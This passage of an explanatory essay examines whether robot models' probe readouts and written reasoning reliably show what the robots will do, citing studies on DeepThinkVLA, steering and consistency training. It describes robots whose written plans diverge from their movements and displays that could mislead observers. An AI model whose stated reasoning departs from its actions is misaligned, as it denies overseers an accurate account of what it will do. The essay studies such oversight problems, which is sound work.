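As with the chess network, a correct probe doesn't show that the robot uses the fact. A probe might correctly detect that a drawer is open even though the network would calculate the same movement if the drawer were shut. Lu and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the movement changed.

Such a display could easily mislead observers. The label "should-move-towards(bowl)" sounds like the robot's intention, but the labelling program worked it out from the stage of the task. In the 50 successful attempts, the robot's next action nearly always matched the label. If the arm later headed for the wrong object, the probe might still report the correct target, and an observer would see an intention that the robot did not have.

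Probes have practical advantages over written text. The robot doesn't have to stop and write, and probes can give a readout for every movement. Software can also check their outputs for contradictions, such as a bowl being on a plate and in a drawer at once. But each probe can cover only a fact that somebody thought of in advance, while written text may include something nobody expected.

### Why the text is still worth showing

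Zawalski and colleagues told their robot to pick up a screwdriver, and it reached for a hammer. An observer who saw only the movement could have blamed poor aim, but the robot's written reasoning showed that the model had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. The researchers warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another, but report that its actions often closely matched its written plan.

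The text can also give people a way to correct the robot. In one study, an operator could interrupt each attempt at the hardest tasks once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT revised the robot's text to match, and the robot continued from the revised version. The success rate rose from 32 to 80 per cent. Two models that wrote no text gained less from the same kind of help. An operator could have noticed many of the mistakes by watching the arm, so these results show the benefit of changing the text more than the benefit of reading it.

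The text is most useful to observers as a forecast. When they read "Turn the knob on the stove", they know what to look for in the next few seconds. They can also check "The gripper is holding the knob" at once, but they can't check a sentence that begins with "because". A display could make this distinction clear by heading the text "Next step, as written by the robot" instead of "Reason".

The display could also warn the observer when the robot's written reasoning does not match its movements. The robot's software tracks whether the gripper is opening or closing, so it could flag text about releasing an object as soon as the gripper closed. With DeepThinkVLA, such warnings would probably be frequent, and the observer would learn from them not to rely on the text.

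Engineers can instead try to prevent the disagreement. The Astribot Team (2025), in *Mind to Hand*, added a stage of training to make a robot's reasoning and actions more consistent. DeepThinkVLA's training was also meant to tie its actions to its text, but the mismatches remained. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the robot considers several possible movements and selects one that fits its written plan. The plan then helps to decide what the robot does, so displaying it would be faithful in that respect, although the display might still give the wrong reason for the plan.

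Correcting only the words on the screen would be a mistake. When Karnik and colleagues steered DeepThinkVLA's text, its statements about what the robot was holding went from 69 to 90 per cent correct, but the robot succeeded no more often (78 per cent of attempts, against 79 before). An observer would have read a more accurate description without learning any more about what the arm would do. If a robot does act on its text, silently correcting the display would be worse. Suppose the model wrote that it was holding the knob and the screen changed this to "The gripper is empty". The observer would lose her only warning that the robot was about to try to turn a knob it wasn't holding.
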